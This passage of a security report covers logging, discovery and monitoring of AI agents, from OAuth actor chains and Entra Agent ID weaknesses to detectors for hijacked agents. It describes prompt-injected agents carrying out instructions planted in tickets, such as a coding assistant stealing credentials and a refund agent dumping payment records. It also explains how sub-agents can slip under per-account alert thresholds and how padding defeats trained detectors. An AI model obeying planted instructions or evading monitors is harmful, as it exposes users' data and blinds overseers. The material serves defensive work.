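Agents often divide a task among other agents. The refund agent might hand the payment lookup to a sub-agent, which exchanges the first token for one of its own. RFC 8693 represents this by nesting one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "paul@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-lookup",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

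The outer actor, payment-lookup, is making the request. The refund agent, which acted earlier, is nested inside it. With more sub-agents the nesting gets deeper, and the first agent in the chain is always the innermost.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the firm doesn't want any agent that reads outside email to reach the payment database, even indirectly. The database may refuse a mail-reading agent that makes the request itself, but it may not use the presence of a mail-reading agent deeper in the chain as a reason to refuse payment-lookup.

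The restriction applies to access decisions, so a SIEM can still alert on the same chain. It is less clear how far an analyst should trust the chain, because an authorization server usually signs the whole token, but RFC 8693 doesn't require each actor to sign its own step. A compromised or badly configured server could leave out an earlier agent or list the wrong one, and the final token would still look valid.

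*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors across token exchanges. The June version defines six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether services can verify it or only see what actors declare. The proposal is still a draft by individual engineers, and services that follow only RFC 8693 aren't required to check the history of actors.

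### How the second name disappears

A chain helps an investigator only if the services along the way keep it. Paul's question could pass through three systems before the query reaches the database:

| Step | Credential presented | Name in the receiving system's log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls an MCP server for payments | Token naming Paul and the agent | Paul, refund-agent |
| The MCP server calls the payments application | New token, obtained without an actor token | Paul |
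| The application queries the database | The application's own database password | payments-app |

An investigator who starts from the database finds payments-app, the account used for every payment query in the firm. If she can match the query to the application's log, she finds Paul's name. He tells her truthfully that he has never opened payment 8841. The agent's name appears only in the MCP server's log, and she has no particular reason to look there.

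According to South, the second step is a weak point because MCP sets rules for how an agent proves its identity to an MCP server but doesn't fully standardise how the server then signs in to the system behind it. Developers often write that part themselves. One registration method also lets any program get an identifier from an MCP server without linking it to a real developer or company, so even the first log may contain a name that nobody can trace.

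Many older systems accept only a simple key. South suggests that a gateway can check the detailed agent token and exchange it for the key that the older system expects. This lets firms connect agents to systems they can't easily change, but the older system will log only the key's account. The gateway therefore has to record both names and an identifier for the request, and later systems should repeat that identifier in their own logs. If they don't, the investigator again has to match queries by time.

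### Forty accounts and one thief

A SIEM commonly groups events by account before it applies a rule. Suppose the firm's rule raises an alert when one account opens more than 500 payment records in a day. If Paul's account opens 4,000, the rule triggers an alert. But if a hijacked agent starts 40 sub-agents, each with its own short-lived account, each can open 100 records without triggering one. Even eight accounts could open 500 records each and avoid the alert.

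Putting all the sub-agents on one account creates the opposite problem. Suppose the refund agent serves the whole company and its account opens 20,000 records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2,000. An extra 4,000 records would put that day's total two standard deviations above the average, so even the cutoff of 2.58 standard deviations that James P. Anderson Co. proposed in 1980 would not flag it.

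Many of the short-lived accounts will also be gone by the time an analyst looks them up, so a name in the log may no longer match anything in the directory.

A better rule would count all activity from the same person, parent agent or session, whichever account carried it out. Delegated tokens make this fairly easy, because Paul remains the subject however many sub-agents join the chain. The SIEM would add up the 40 sub-agents' reads under his name and raise the alert. For agents that don't act for a user, each event needs a field that identifies the parent. The SIEM also has to store these links when the events arrive, since it may be too late to look them up in the directory afterwards.

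### Microsoft gives agents their own accounts

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory that many companies use to manage accounts and sign-ins. Its Agent ID feature gives each agent its own identity. South expected companies to start with an improved kind of service account. Agent ID largely fits that description because Microsoft built it on the service principals that applications already use in the directory.

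Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes the main parts of Entra Agent ID. A blueprint is a template for a group of agents. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one organisation's directory, called a tenant. Each agent identity under it is the account an agent uses to reach other systems. An agent can also have an agent user, a second account that behaves much like an employee's.

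The agent identity has no password or key of its own. The blueprint holds the credential and uses it to obtain an exchange token for one agent identity. The agent identity then trades that token for an access token to the system it needs to reach. In the autonomous version, the agent acts under its own name, as in the fourth log line. In the on-behalf-of version, it acts for a signed-in user, which is closer to the third. A firm that has adopted Agent ID may therefore still have to interpret several kinds of log line.

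Microsoft has added agent information to its sign-in logs and offers an "is Agent" filter to find it. Agents can sign in with either a user's permissions or their own, so Microsoft says their sign-ins may appear in any of the four kinds of sign-in log. An analyst who searches only the log for applications could miss an agent that signed in with a user's permissions. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* acknowledges that existing rules and alerts don't recognise the new agent types. It tells customers to update those rules and alerts, and rates the work as low effort.

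These logs show only that an agent obtained access to a system. The agent might then run one query or a thousand with the same token, so the investigator still needs the database's log to see the queries.

Agent identities also have owners and sponsors. An owner can change an object's settings. A sponsor is a person listed in the directory for the agent, but in Compass Security's tests, sponsors' only technical control was the ability to add other sponsors. The company tried about 460 combinations of roles, permissions and actions, and 60 succeeded. Owners of a blueprint could carry out every action tested on it, including adding a new credential.

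That power weakens the separation between people and agents. In one demonstration, an attacker who controlled a blueprint owner's account added a secret to the blueprint and used it to sign in as one of its agents. The agent had permission to assign directory roles, so the attacker used it to give the owner's account the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory. The token from that sign-in identified the agent, even though a person controlled every step. To make sense of the attack, an investigator would need to read the agent's sign-in record together with the record of the new secret.

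The sponsor's name is not always good evidence either. Some blueprints come from outside suppliers, who keep the credential in their own tenant. Compass Security showed that if an administrator approves a malicious blueprint, the attacker can create new agent identities in the victim's directory. Each identity must have a sponsor, but the attacker only has to supply the address of a valid user in the victim's organisation, so the listed sponsor may never have heard of the agent.

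Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach all of its agent identities, whichever tenants they are in. Agents with separate names in the log may therefore share a credential, and if it is stolen, suspicious activity could appear under hundreds of names.

Microsoft restricts what these identities can do. For example, nobody can make an agent a Global Administrator directly. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, the directory blocked 97 and accepted 944. It blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` but accepted `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets an agent add credentials to other applications. Some permissions come from the blueprint and don't appear on the agent identity, so an investigator who checks only the agent's own entry may underestimate what the agent could have done.

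Compass Security's free tool EntraFalcon collects these inherited permissions and gives each identity a risk score, based mainly on what the identity could do and who controls it. A harmless agent with powerful permissions may therefore score higher than a hijacked agent with modest ones. The score is useful for deciding which agents to review first, but a high score isn't evidence that an agent has misbehaved.

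The research took about two weeks and didn't cover Microsoft's conditional access rules, which can block sign-ins. Microsoft may have changed some details since June. These limits cast less doubt on the dependence on the blueprint's credential, because it follows from how agent identities sign in.

### Standards work is still at an early stage

Microsoft's system is one of several that vendors are developing. South warns that an agent could end up with dozens of identities that don't work together. According to the paper, existing standards are adequate for a single agent that uses several tools within one company. They work much less well when an agent deals with other companies or hands part of its task to their agents, because no single directory or log covers the whole chain.

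The US standards agency, NIST, has begun to address the problem. In January 2026 it published a general call for evidence, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. A more specific paper followed in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products.

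NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents, which standards they rely on, and how they identify agents and audit their actions. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny an action, and about controls against prompt injection. A system can identify an agent perfectly and still fail to stop a prompt injection.

In its March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what users and agents expect of identity systems and what developers have built. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to NIST's February paper.

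By June, NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and planned to publish more material and take comments along the way, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo is due to present the next steps on 10 November. For now, a company that wants both names in its logs has to build much of the system itself from OAuth and its vendors' products.

### When a thief has the right credential

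Accurate names in a log help less when someone steals the credential behind them. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's website chatbot. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Each connection had its own OAuth token, which let the chatbot reach Salesforce without an employee signing in.

Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies. They searched the data for passwords and keys, including AWS keys, that might open other systems. SC Media reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

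Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline. The attacker first logged in with the integration's credential on 12 August. Over the next few days, they counted the records, studied how support cases were organised and checked Salesforce's limits on automated requests. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, eleven days after the first login.

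The credential was valid, and the integration had permission to read the data. A rule that checked only the account and its permissions would have accepted the requests as Drift's.

The traffic was imperfectly disguised, however. Larsen and colleagues list 20 suspicious network addresses, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They also list unusual names that the attackers' programs used to identify themselves, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A company that knew what software Drift used and where it normally connected from could have looked for unfamiliar names or addresses.

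Checking only for Tor would probably not have protected Cloudflare, because the two addresses in its timeline belonged to AWS and DigitalOcean, ordinary cloud providers where a chatbot company might well run its software. A stricter rule could accept the credential only from addresses Salesloft had confirmed as its own. Cloudflare now recommends restrictions of this kind, though they would not stop an attacker who controlled Salesloft's servers.

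Cloudflare could later reconstruct the attack because deleting the job did not remove all the logs. Its investigators knew where to search from the integration's name, but they needed the addresses, queries and times to separate the thief's activity from the chatbot's.

### The confused deputy

The refund agent can still follow an attacker's instructions even if nobody has stolen anything, the agent has its own identity, its token names Paul correctly and every service records both names. The coding assistant followed such instructions when it read the planted ticket.

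Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in "The Confused Deputy" (1988). His example was a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' billing records.

Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost. The compiler was the deputy. The system's operators had given it authority for one purpose, and it used that authority for a purpose that a customer had chosen.

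A perfect audit log would have correctly identified the compiler as the program that wrote to the billing file, which it was permitted to do. To expose the misuse, the log would also have needed to show where the file name came from and that the person who supplied it had no right to use it that way.

Hardy's remedy was to pass the authority for each request along with the request. A user who wanted debugging output in a certain file would have to supply both the file's name and permission to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. Programs designed this way don't have to infer whose authority applies.

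The remedy is harder to apply to an agent because the refund agent's input doesn't separate Paul's question from the customer's ticket, whereas the compiler received the file name in a known place, apart from its other instructions. The firm could limit the damage by giving the agent a token that covers only this customer's payments. But the agent learns which payment it needs by reading the ticket, so another program would have to check that the payment belongs to the customer before issuing the token.

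Suppose the firm has no such check, and the ticket contains a line asking for everyone's payment records. The database then logs:

```
14:02:19  user=paul  actor=refund-agent  SELECT * FROM payments
```

Both names are correct, because Paul authorised the agent and the agent ran the query. But the person who wanted the records wrote the ticket, and the log has no field for their name.

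## How can an organisation find the agents it does not know about?

The investigator in the refund case knew the agent existed because her firm had set it up, but employees also set up agents without telling anyone. Suppose Marie in accounts wants an agent to read her mailbox, find unpaid invoices and draft reminders. She could install one on her laptop, connect an online service to her mailbox, let an agent drive her browser, or build one in the office software her firm already uses.

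Security teams have long had similar trouble finding unapproved applications, which they call shadow IT. They mostly look for agents with the tools they bought to find those applications.

### How discovery tools find devices and applications

A network scanner tries to connect to every address in a range on a chosen set of ports, the numbered entry points where programs accept connections. When something answers, the scanner identifies the program by comparing the reply with known patterns, such as the title of a login page. This works well for printers and servers, but it can't find a program that accepts no connections or a laptop that is at home during the scan.

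Other tools read logs of outgoing traffic. A computer normally gets a website's address from a domain name system (DNS) server before connecting to it, so DNS logs list the sites that employees' computers look up. Proxy logs also record how much data the computers send. A discovery tool compares the site names with a catalogue of online services and might report that 60 people use a file-sharing site that nobody approved. Neither log will show the sites an employee visits on their own phone over a mobile network.

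A software inventory relies on a management program on company computers to list the installed applications and packages. The inventory does not include computers without that program.

The firm's directory also records application consents. If Marie clicks "Allow" so that an online service can read her mailbox, the directory stores the service's name, her account and the permissions she granted. It has no such record if she instead sets her mailbox to forward everything to the service.

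### What each signal reveals about agents

Most agents send requests to a language model over the internet, so DNS and proxy logs often contain the model provider's domain. However, ordinary chatbot use produces similar entries. Elastic, a SIEM vendor, offers a rule that detects connections to common model providers, but recommends using it to learn what legitimate traffic looks like, not to flag malicious activity. Requests every few seconds through the night would suggest a program rather than a person. An agent that reaches its model through a company gateway may not match a list of provider domains.

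Consent records are more specific, because they show what an application is allowed to do. A service with permission to read and send Marie's mail is worth reviewing whether or not it contains an agent. But the record usually doesn't show whether an agent is present, and a calendar application she approved two years ago may have gained one last month under the same permissions.

Processes and files on a computer give the most direct evidence of an agent. Security teams had to start checking for them quickly in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, spread within weeks. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer or a rented server, takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can act on email, files and other services.

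CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes how the company's EDR and inventory products look for OpenClaw by checking DNS requests for openclaw.ai, installed packages, running processes, background services and configuration folders in every user's home directory. The folders are useful because they remain when the agent isn't running. Granot (2026), in *Introducing Astrix’s OpenClaw Scanner*, describes a method that searches records the organisation's EDR has already collected, without running anything new on employees' machines.

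These searches work because someone has studied OpenClaw and knows which names to look for. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and CrowdStrike's removal tool still has to look for a folder called `.clawdbot`. If Marie gets a chatbot to write a 50-line invoice agent in Python, there is no known folder or package to search for, and the process list shows only Python.

Cloud and office platforms keep registries of the agents that people build on them, often with the creator's name and the creation date. Some directories, such as Microsoft's, also give agents their own identities, which provides a second list. Both lists can be nearly complete for their own platform, but neither includes an agent on an employee's laptop. An agent that signs in with an ordinary service account may be in the directory without being marked as an agent.

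Many agent programs keep a configuration file that lists the MCP servers they can use. Uber's sensor collects these files from employees' laptops. The files show that an agent is installed and some of what it can reach, such as the payments system. Employees can choose from many servers. Li and colleagues report that one public marketplace listed more than 16,800 in 2025. The files omit tools built into the agent program, including the ability to run shell commands. A network scan misses these tools too. It also misses MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent, because they exchange messages directly with the agent program and open no port.

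### Four agents that are hard to find

Some agents run on a software vendor's servers. If Marie connects her mailbox to an online invoice agent, nothing new runs on her laptop, and the traffic to the model leaves from the vendor's network. The firm still has a record of her consent and the mailbox's log, which shows an application reading her mail from the vendor's network addresses. If a vendor that already stores the firm's invoices adds an agent to its product, there may be no new consent, in which case the security team has to learn of the change from the vendor, through the contract or the release notes.

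**An agent driving a browser** appears in other systems' logs under its user's name, like the agent in Paul's session. An inventory of browser extensions will find it if it is an extension. If it is built into a browser the firm approved, the inventory lists only the browser, so the firm has to check or control the feature through the browser's management settings.

Marie's agent may use a model stored on her laptop, in which case it sends no requests to a model provider. The download probably left one large entry in the proxy log, since model files are usually several gigabytes. A search for common model file formats and the programs that run them will find most casual installations.

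When an agent is built inside an approved platform, its traffic goes to a domain the firm uses all day, the platform already has access to the mailbox, and no new program appears on the laptop. The platform's registry may therefore be the only list that includes the agent. The security team needs permission to export that registry, and in many firms a different department controls that permission.

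Starting from the data instead often helps. A team can list every account and application that read the payment database in the past month and ask someone to explain each one. That would find the vendor's agent and perhaps the one in the office platform, wherever they run. It wouldn't reveal the browser agent, because that agent appears as Marie, who is supposed to be on the list.

### An agent that exists for ten minutes

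Many discovery tools take a snapshot at fixed intervals. Suppose a tool lists running agents once a day, and an agent starts at a random time, works for ten minutes and disappears. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the snapshot catches it is

10 / 1,440 ≈ 0.7%

If a firm's employees start 100 agents a day that each run for ten minutes, a discovery tool that takes one snapshot a day will find fewer than one of them on average. Hourly snapshots raise the chance of finding each agent to 10/60, or about 17%. An agent that runs for ten minutes at a new random time every day has only about a 19% chance of appearing in a month of daily snapshots. To be sure of catching every ten-minute agent, the tool would have to take a snapshot at least every ten minutes.

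The better approach is to record creation events, such as a process starting, a platform registering a new agent, the directory issuing a credential or an employee granting consent. These records catch an agent however briefly it runs. Snapshots are still necessary to find agents that started before the logging did or whose creation event was lost. The calculation also applies only to things that disappear with the agent. If Marie's agent leaves a configuration folder on her laptop, the next daily snapshot of files will find it.

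Evidence from MCP servers on the public internet suggests that lists of discovered agents can go out of date within days. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 servers on 21 July but could not reach 193 of them (42%) three days later. Some were probably only temporarily offline, since a scanner cannot distinguish a disconnected laptop from a deleted server. A firm relying on a weekly list would have had the same problem.

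### Counting MCP servers from outside

Several groups have searched the internet for MCP servers. To test an address, the scanner sends the message that an agent program normally uses to open a connection, and a real MCP server returns a structured reply with its protocol version and capabilities. This test is simple and fairly reliable, but it is difficult to choose which of the internet's many millions of web addresses to test.

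Cruz, in *It's 2 AM*, describes a search in late 2025 by Bitsight, a company that rates firms' security. Bitsight selected addresses that had "mcp" in the name or returned telltale response headers, then tried three common paths on each. Censys, a company that maps the internet, describes a wider scan in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 28,715 candidate servers from two security search engines. Padilla, an independent researcher, combined eleven sources, including software registries and public records of website certificates.

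| Study | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Late 2025 | About 1,000 servers without authorization |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 had no authentication |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 servers confirmed over four runs |

The table is a poor guide to growth because each study covered different places. Censys had counted more than 21,000 servers by 6 May, but it had only started collecting data on 24 April, so much of the rise may come from its scanner finding servers that already existed. False positives don't seem to be the main problem. When Zhou and colleagues manually checked 100 of the servers in their study, they found one mistake.

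A server without OAuth may still require a key or another kind of token. Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth and at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, but the OAuth figure alone does not show that. In the run of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credential. Zhou and colleagues report that 40.55% of servers in a much larger sample had no authentication.

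Not every open server is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated ones and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. Censys found about 90 servers offering tools with names such as `run_command`. It also found one advertising production database settings and keys, but that server was probably a decoy for attackers.

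A firm can use the same kind of scan to look for its own exposed servers, provided it knows which addresses it uses. Amazon's networks hosted 22% of the services Censys found, and an Amazon address doesn't show which customer rents it. Outside scans also miss every server that runs locally or behind a firewall. Padilla thinks local servers may be the majority.

### How far did OpenClaw spread?

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Many users put its control panel on the public internet so that they could reach it from elsewhere, which also allowed scanners to find it. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, records that a security researcher had found hundreds of exposed panels by 25 January 2026.

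Commercial scanners soon found far more. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any panel already renamed to OpenClaw. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that Bitsight's regular sweep, which covers hundreds of ports and takes a long time, found almost 1,000 instances between 1 and 27 January. Bitsight then ran a daily scan of OpenClaw's default port alone and had found more than 30,000 distinct instances by 8 February. This is a running total over thirteen days, so the number online at any one time may have been lower.

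Later counts disagree. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, relays a figure from the rating company SecurityScorecard that was far above counts reported earlier the same day. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of about 500,000 instances, while longform.social, a weak source, attributes a count of 63,070 to Censys for 31 March. Growth can't explain an eightfold difference at about the same date. The early figures of 20,000 to 30,000 are more believable, because two companies reached them separately and described how. Both companies sell exposure monitoring, though, so they have some interest in reporting large numbers.

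A visible panel is not necessarily open to strangers, since most of those that Censys saw required a token. However, Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as a token.

For an employer, it is more important to know how many staff have installed OpenClaw, but outside scans can't show this because they miss installations with the default settings. Cruz matched exposed addresses to organisations and found some in healthcare, finance and government. The largest group was in the technology sector, which includes hosting companies whose customers may own the installations.

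A firm would learn more about unapproved agents by searching its own laptops than from either of two reports by security vendors. Token Security (2026), which sells agent discovery, says in a headline about OpenClaw that one in five "have it installed", but the headline doesn't specify whether that means companies or people. If it means companies, a company counts even if only one employee has installed it. If a fifth of companies had one installation each and every company had 5,000 staff, only one employee in 25,000 would have installed it. A vendor's customers are also a poor sample of companies in general, since they may have bought the product because they were worried about agents. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* likewise relies on the company's own data when it describes a visible spillover of OpenClaw into corporate networks.

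### What to write down about each agent

Finding Marie's agent gives the security team a name and perhaps a laptop. To judge the risk, they also need to know what it can do. A useful inventory record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Marie's agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Marie, accounts department |
| Purpose | Draft reminders for unpaid invoices |
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
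| Tools | Search mail, read mail, draft mail |
| Credentials | Token for Marie's mailbox |
| Reachable data | All of Marie's mail, including messages about salaries |
| Start | 3 March |
| Expiry | 3 June, unless Marie renews it |

The agent's stated purpose covers only invoices, but its token gives access to the whole mailbox. A configuration file doesn't show all the data the agent can reach, so the team has to work that out from its tools and credentials together. One broad tool can change the answer completely. If the agent can also run shell commands, for example, it can reach every file that Marie's account can open, including any other credentials stored there. The token should stop working on the expiry date, because otherwise the date has no effect.

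Even a complete list of tools is not fully reliable, because tool names can be misleading and a server can change its tools after a user has approved them. To detect such changes, Padilla's test program requests the list twice, at least 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and reports any difference that the server hasn't announced.

OpenClaw users can add skills from a public registry, and automatic checks of these skills are not very reliable. *After the Party* (2026) compared several scanners with a reference standard and found that they caught between 22% and 61% of the cases they should have flagged. It also found tens of thousands of registry entries with signs that they run shell commands and use the network. Either ability may be legitimate, so the security team can't simply ban every skill that has one.

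The record therefore needs a history. Suppose Marie adds a skill in May that runs shell commands. An inventory that only checks whether the agent exists would show the same agent with the same owner as in March, although the agent can now read her whole laptop. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes a program that shows one way to build this history. The program reads an OpenClaw installation's logs, transcripts and configuration changes, puts them on one timeline and tracks changes to the agent's tools, models and permissions.

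## Can rules and behavioural baselines tell a harmful agent from a useful one?

Once a firm has found its agents and recorded their sessions, it still has to pick out the harmful ones. Uber's 10,000 sessions a day are far more than its analysts could read, so software has to choose the few they see. It can do this in three main ways. A rule raises an alert when a particular outcome occurs, such as a client list leaving the network. A baseline raises one when an agent departs from its past behaviour. The newest method uses a second language model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request.

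A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, its precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. If attacks are rare enough, a detector with a very low false positive rate can still have very low precision.

### Rules about outcomes

A rule about an outcome applies whatever the cause. If a firm forbids sending client lists to outside addresses, an upload breaks the rule whether a thief, a careless employee or a hijacked agent caused it. Many existing rules therefore remain useful for monitoring agents. They also take little computing power to run, and an analyst can see at once why one raised an alert.

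Rules work poorly when harmful and useful activity look alike. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a test in which an agent and an ordinary script did the same work through the same command shell, with the same pattern of connections. They differed only in the remote service they connected to. Rules based only on behaviour flagged both programs or missed both. A detector that also checked for connections to a known model provider flagged only the agent.

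Two sessions of the same agent can also be hard to tell apart. The assistant that received the "waffles" ticket took the same kinds of steps as one fixing an ordinary fault. A rule can distinguish the two only if someone has already listed the sensitive files or the trusted servers.

*Detecting Shadow AI* argues that the useful question is whether the firm has authorised the tool, because an agent does what its user asked, with the user's rights. This works for finding unapproved agents, which is the paper's subject. The premise fails under prompt injection, when an approved agent does something its user never asked for.

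Rules can also miss variants of an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that making a rule more general catches more variants but also causes more false alarms. In the tests it reviews, which were run for the US defence research agency DARPA, rule-based detectors caught a much smaller share of new attacks than of known ones. Agents make new variants easy to produce. For example, an assistant can read the credentials file with its built-in file function, a shell command or a script it writes on the spot.

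### Why baselines weaken

A behavioural baseline works for Marie because her job changes slowly. A coding assistant may write tests, move a database and reformat a spreadsheet for the same developer in a single day. After a month of such varied work, a baseline built from the assistant's past behaviour rules out very little.

The model behind an agent can also change overnight. If a new version read twelve files before answering, where the old one read three, every assistant in the firm would depart from its baseline on the same morning, and the security team would have to ignore the alerts until the monitoring tool had learned the new pattern. Behaviour can vary even without an update. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentGuardian* that a model may produce different outputs for identical inputs, which can lead an agent to repeat a tool call or choose the wrong tool.

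Agents' speed also makes it hard to set limits. Marie could not open 4,000 client files in ten minutes, but an agent checking the year's invoices might do so for good reason. A limit based on human speed would raise an alert at every such check, but raising it enough to allow the check would also allow a theft of the same size.

Finally, as with the refund agent's shared account, one session's theft can disappear in a busy account's total. Suppose an agent's account runs 300 independent sessions a day, and the number of records each opens has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The account's daily total then has an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation of

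4 × √300 ≈ 69

If a hijacked session opens 100 records instead of 5, the account's daily total rises by 95, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small a rise for anyone to investigate. But the session itself is nearly 24 standard deviations above the per-session average. Firms that keep baselines for agents should therefore calculate them per session as well as per account, which requires session identifiers that many logs lack.

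Vendors of behaviour analytics argue that agents increase the need for it. In *Why Autonomy Breaks Traditional Security Operations Workflows*, an article for the monitoring company Exabeam, Willbanks (2026) argues that the risk from agents builds up through long sequences of permitted actions, so tools should compare each identity with its own history, but she gives no measurements. Baselines might help most with slow attacks, for example when a planted document alters an agent's long-term memory and the effect appears weeks later in another session. However, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests such attacks, so the claim remains largely untested.

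### Agents with one job

Baselines should work better for an agent with fixed duties. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments. The agent first looks up keywords, then analyses the description, then calls a tool for each department it recommends. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

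Their system, TraceAegis, learns this structure from past sessions. It sorts the tools into levels and treats those on the same level as interchangeable, so either order of departments is normal. An agent that recommends a department before it looks up the symptoms fails the check on order. A second check covers meaning and would flag an agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. TraceAegis needs only the tool calls and results, which a gateway can record.

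Liu and colleagues tested it on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. They report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The system also identified attacks that a technology company's own security testers had staged.

These are good scores, but a busy clinic might still find the false alarms tiresome. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate that about half of the sessions in the TraceAegis tests were abnormal. If precision and recall were both 0.93 in such a test, the false positive rate would be 7%. At that rate, a clinic with 200 harmless sessions a day would get 14 false alarms a day.

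AgentGuardian, a system by Abaev and colleagues, turns the baseline into permissions. Users run the agent on valid requests for a trial period, while the system records the order in which the agent calls tools and the kinds of input each tool receives, such as email addresses within the company. Afterwards, it raises an alert or stops the agent when a call falls outside the recorded patterns.

This would work well for the refund agent, whose steps hardly vary, so a request for every customer's payments would fall outside the pattern. It would work much less well for a coding assistant, because a month of ordinary work would probably include reading a file after a ticket and making a web request after reading a file. The assistant steals the credentials through exactly those steps, so only restricting which files it can read or which addresses it can contact could stop the theft.

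AgentGuardian assumes that nobody misleads the agent during the trial. Administrators can remove rare inputs from the record before the system learns from them, although some of these will be legitimate. TraceAegis has a related weakness, because new sessions can add to the relationships it has learned but cannot cancel them. If an attack went unnoticed in the training sessions, the system would keep treating the attack's steps as normal until someone found and removed it.

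Published measurements of agent baselines come mostly from test scenarios and staged attacks like these. Measurements from everyday company use, with real tasks and model updates, are hard to find.

### Learning from labelled attacks

Some researchers instead train a detector on both harmless and hijacked sessions. Results can look excellent within a single test set, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one detector, built on 35,000 synthetic sessions, that flagged 66.7% of harmless sessions.

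Abbasi and colleagues examined why such detectors might fail outside the laboratory. They trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and simulated new tools by hiding tool names at test time. A detector that read the sequence of tool calls flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when every name was visible and 73.7% when every name was hidden. Training it with some names hidden kept the rate between 5% and 7%, so developers can fix much of this particular problem.

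The researchers then tried the trained detectors on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. None ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones more reliably than chance. One detector that read the full text had been almost perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but that result may be weak evidence that it can recognise attacks more generally. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so the detector could succeed by looking for them.

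An attacker could also exploit the features that these detectors rely on. Hijacked sessions in AgentDrift tended to contain shorter tool results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector's fell from 68% to zero. They didn't test whether agents would still follow the padded instructions.

### Does the action fit the request?

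Even without training on past attacks, an analyst could see that the developer's request for a summary didn't require opening her credentials file. The third method tries to use a language model to automate this comparison between what the user requested and what the agent did.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's free LlamaFirewall software, is a simple version. It gives a second model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. In the version Abbasi and colleagues tested, the second model receives the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result. This keeps instructions planted in a ticket from reaching the second model, which might otherwise follow them too.

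Leaving out the results makes the assistant's actions harder to judge when the request is broad. If the developer asks her assistant to fix whatever the ticket describes, nearly everything about the task is in the ticket, and a model that can't read it has little basis for deciding whether the assistant should have opened a particular file.

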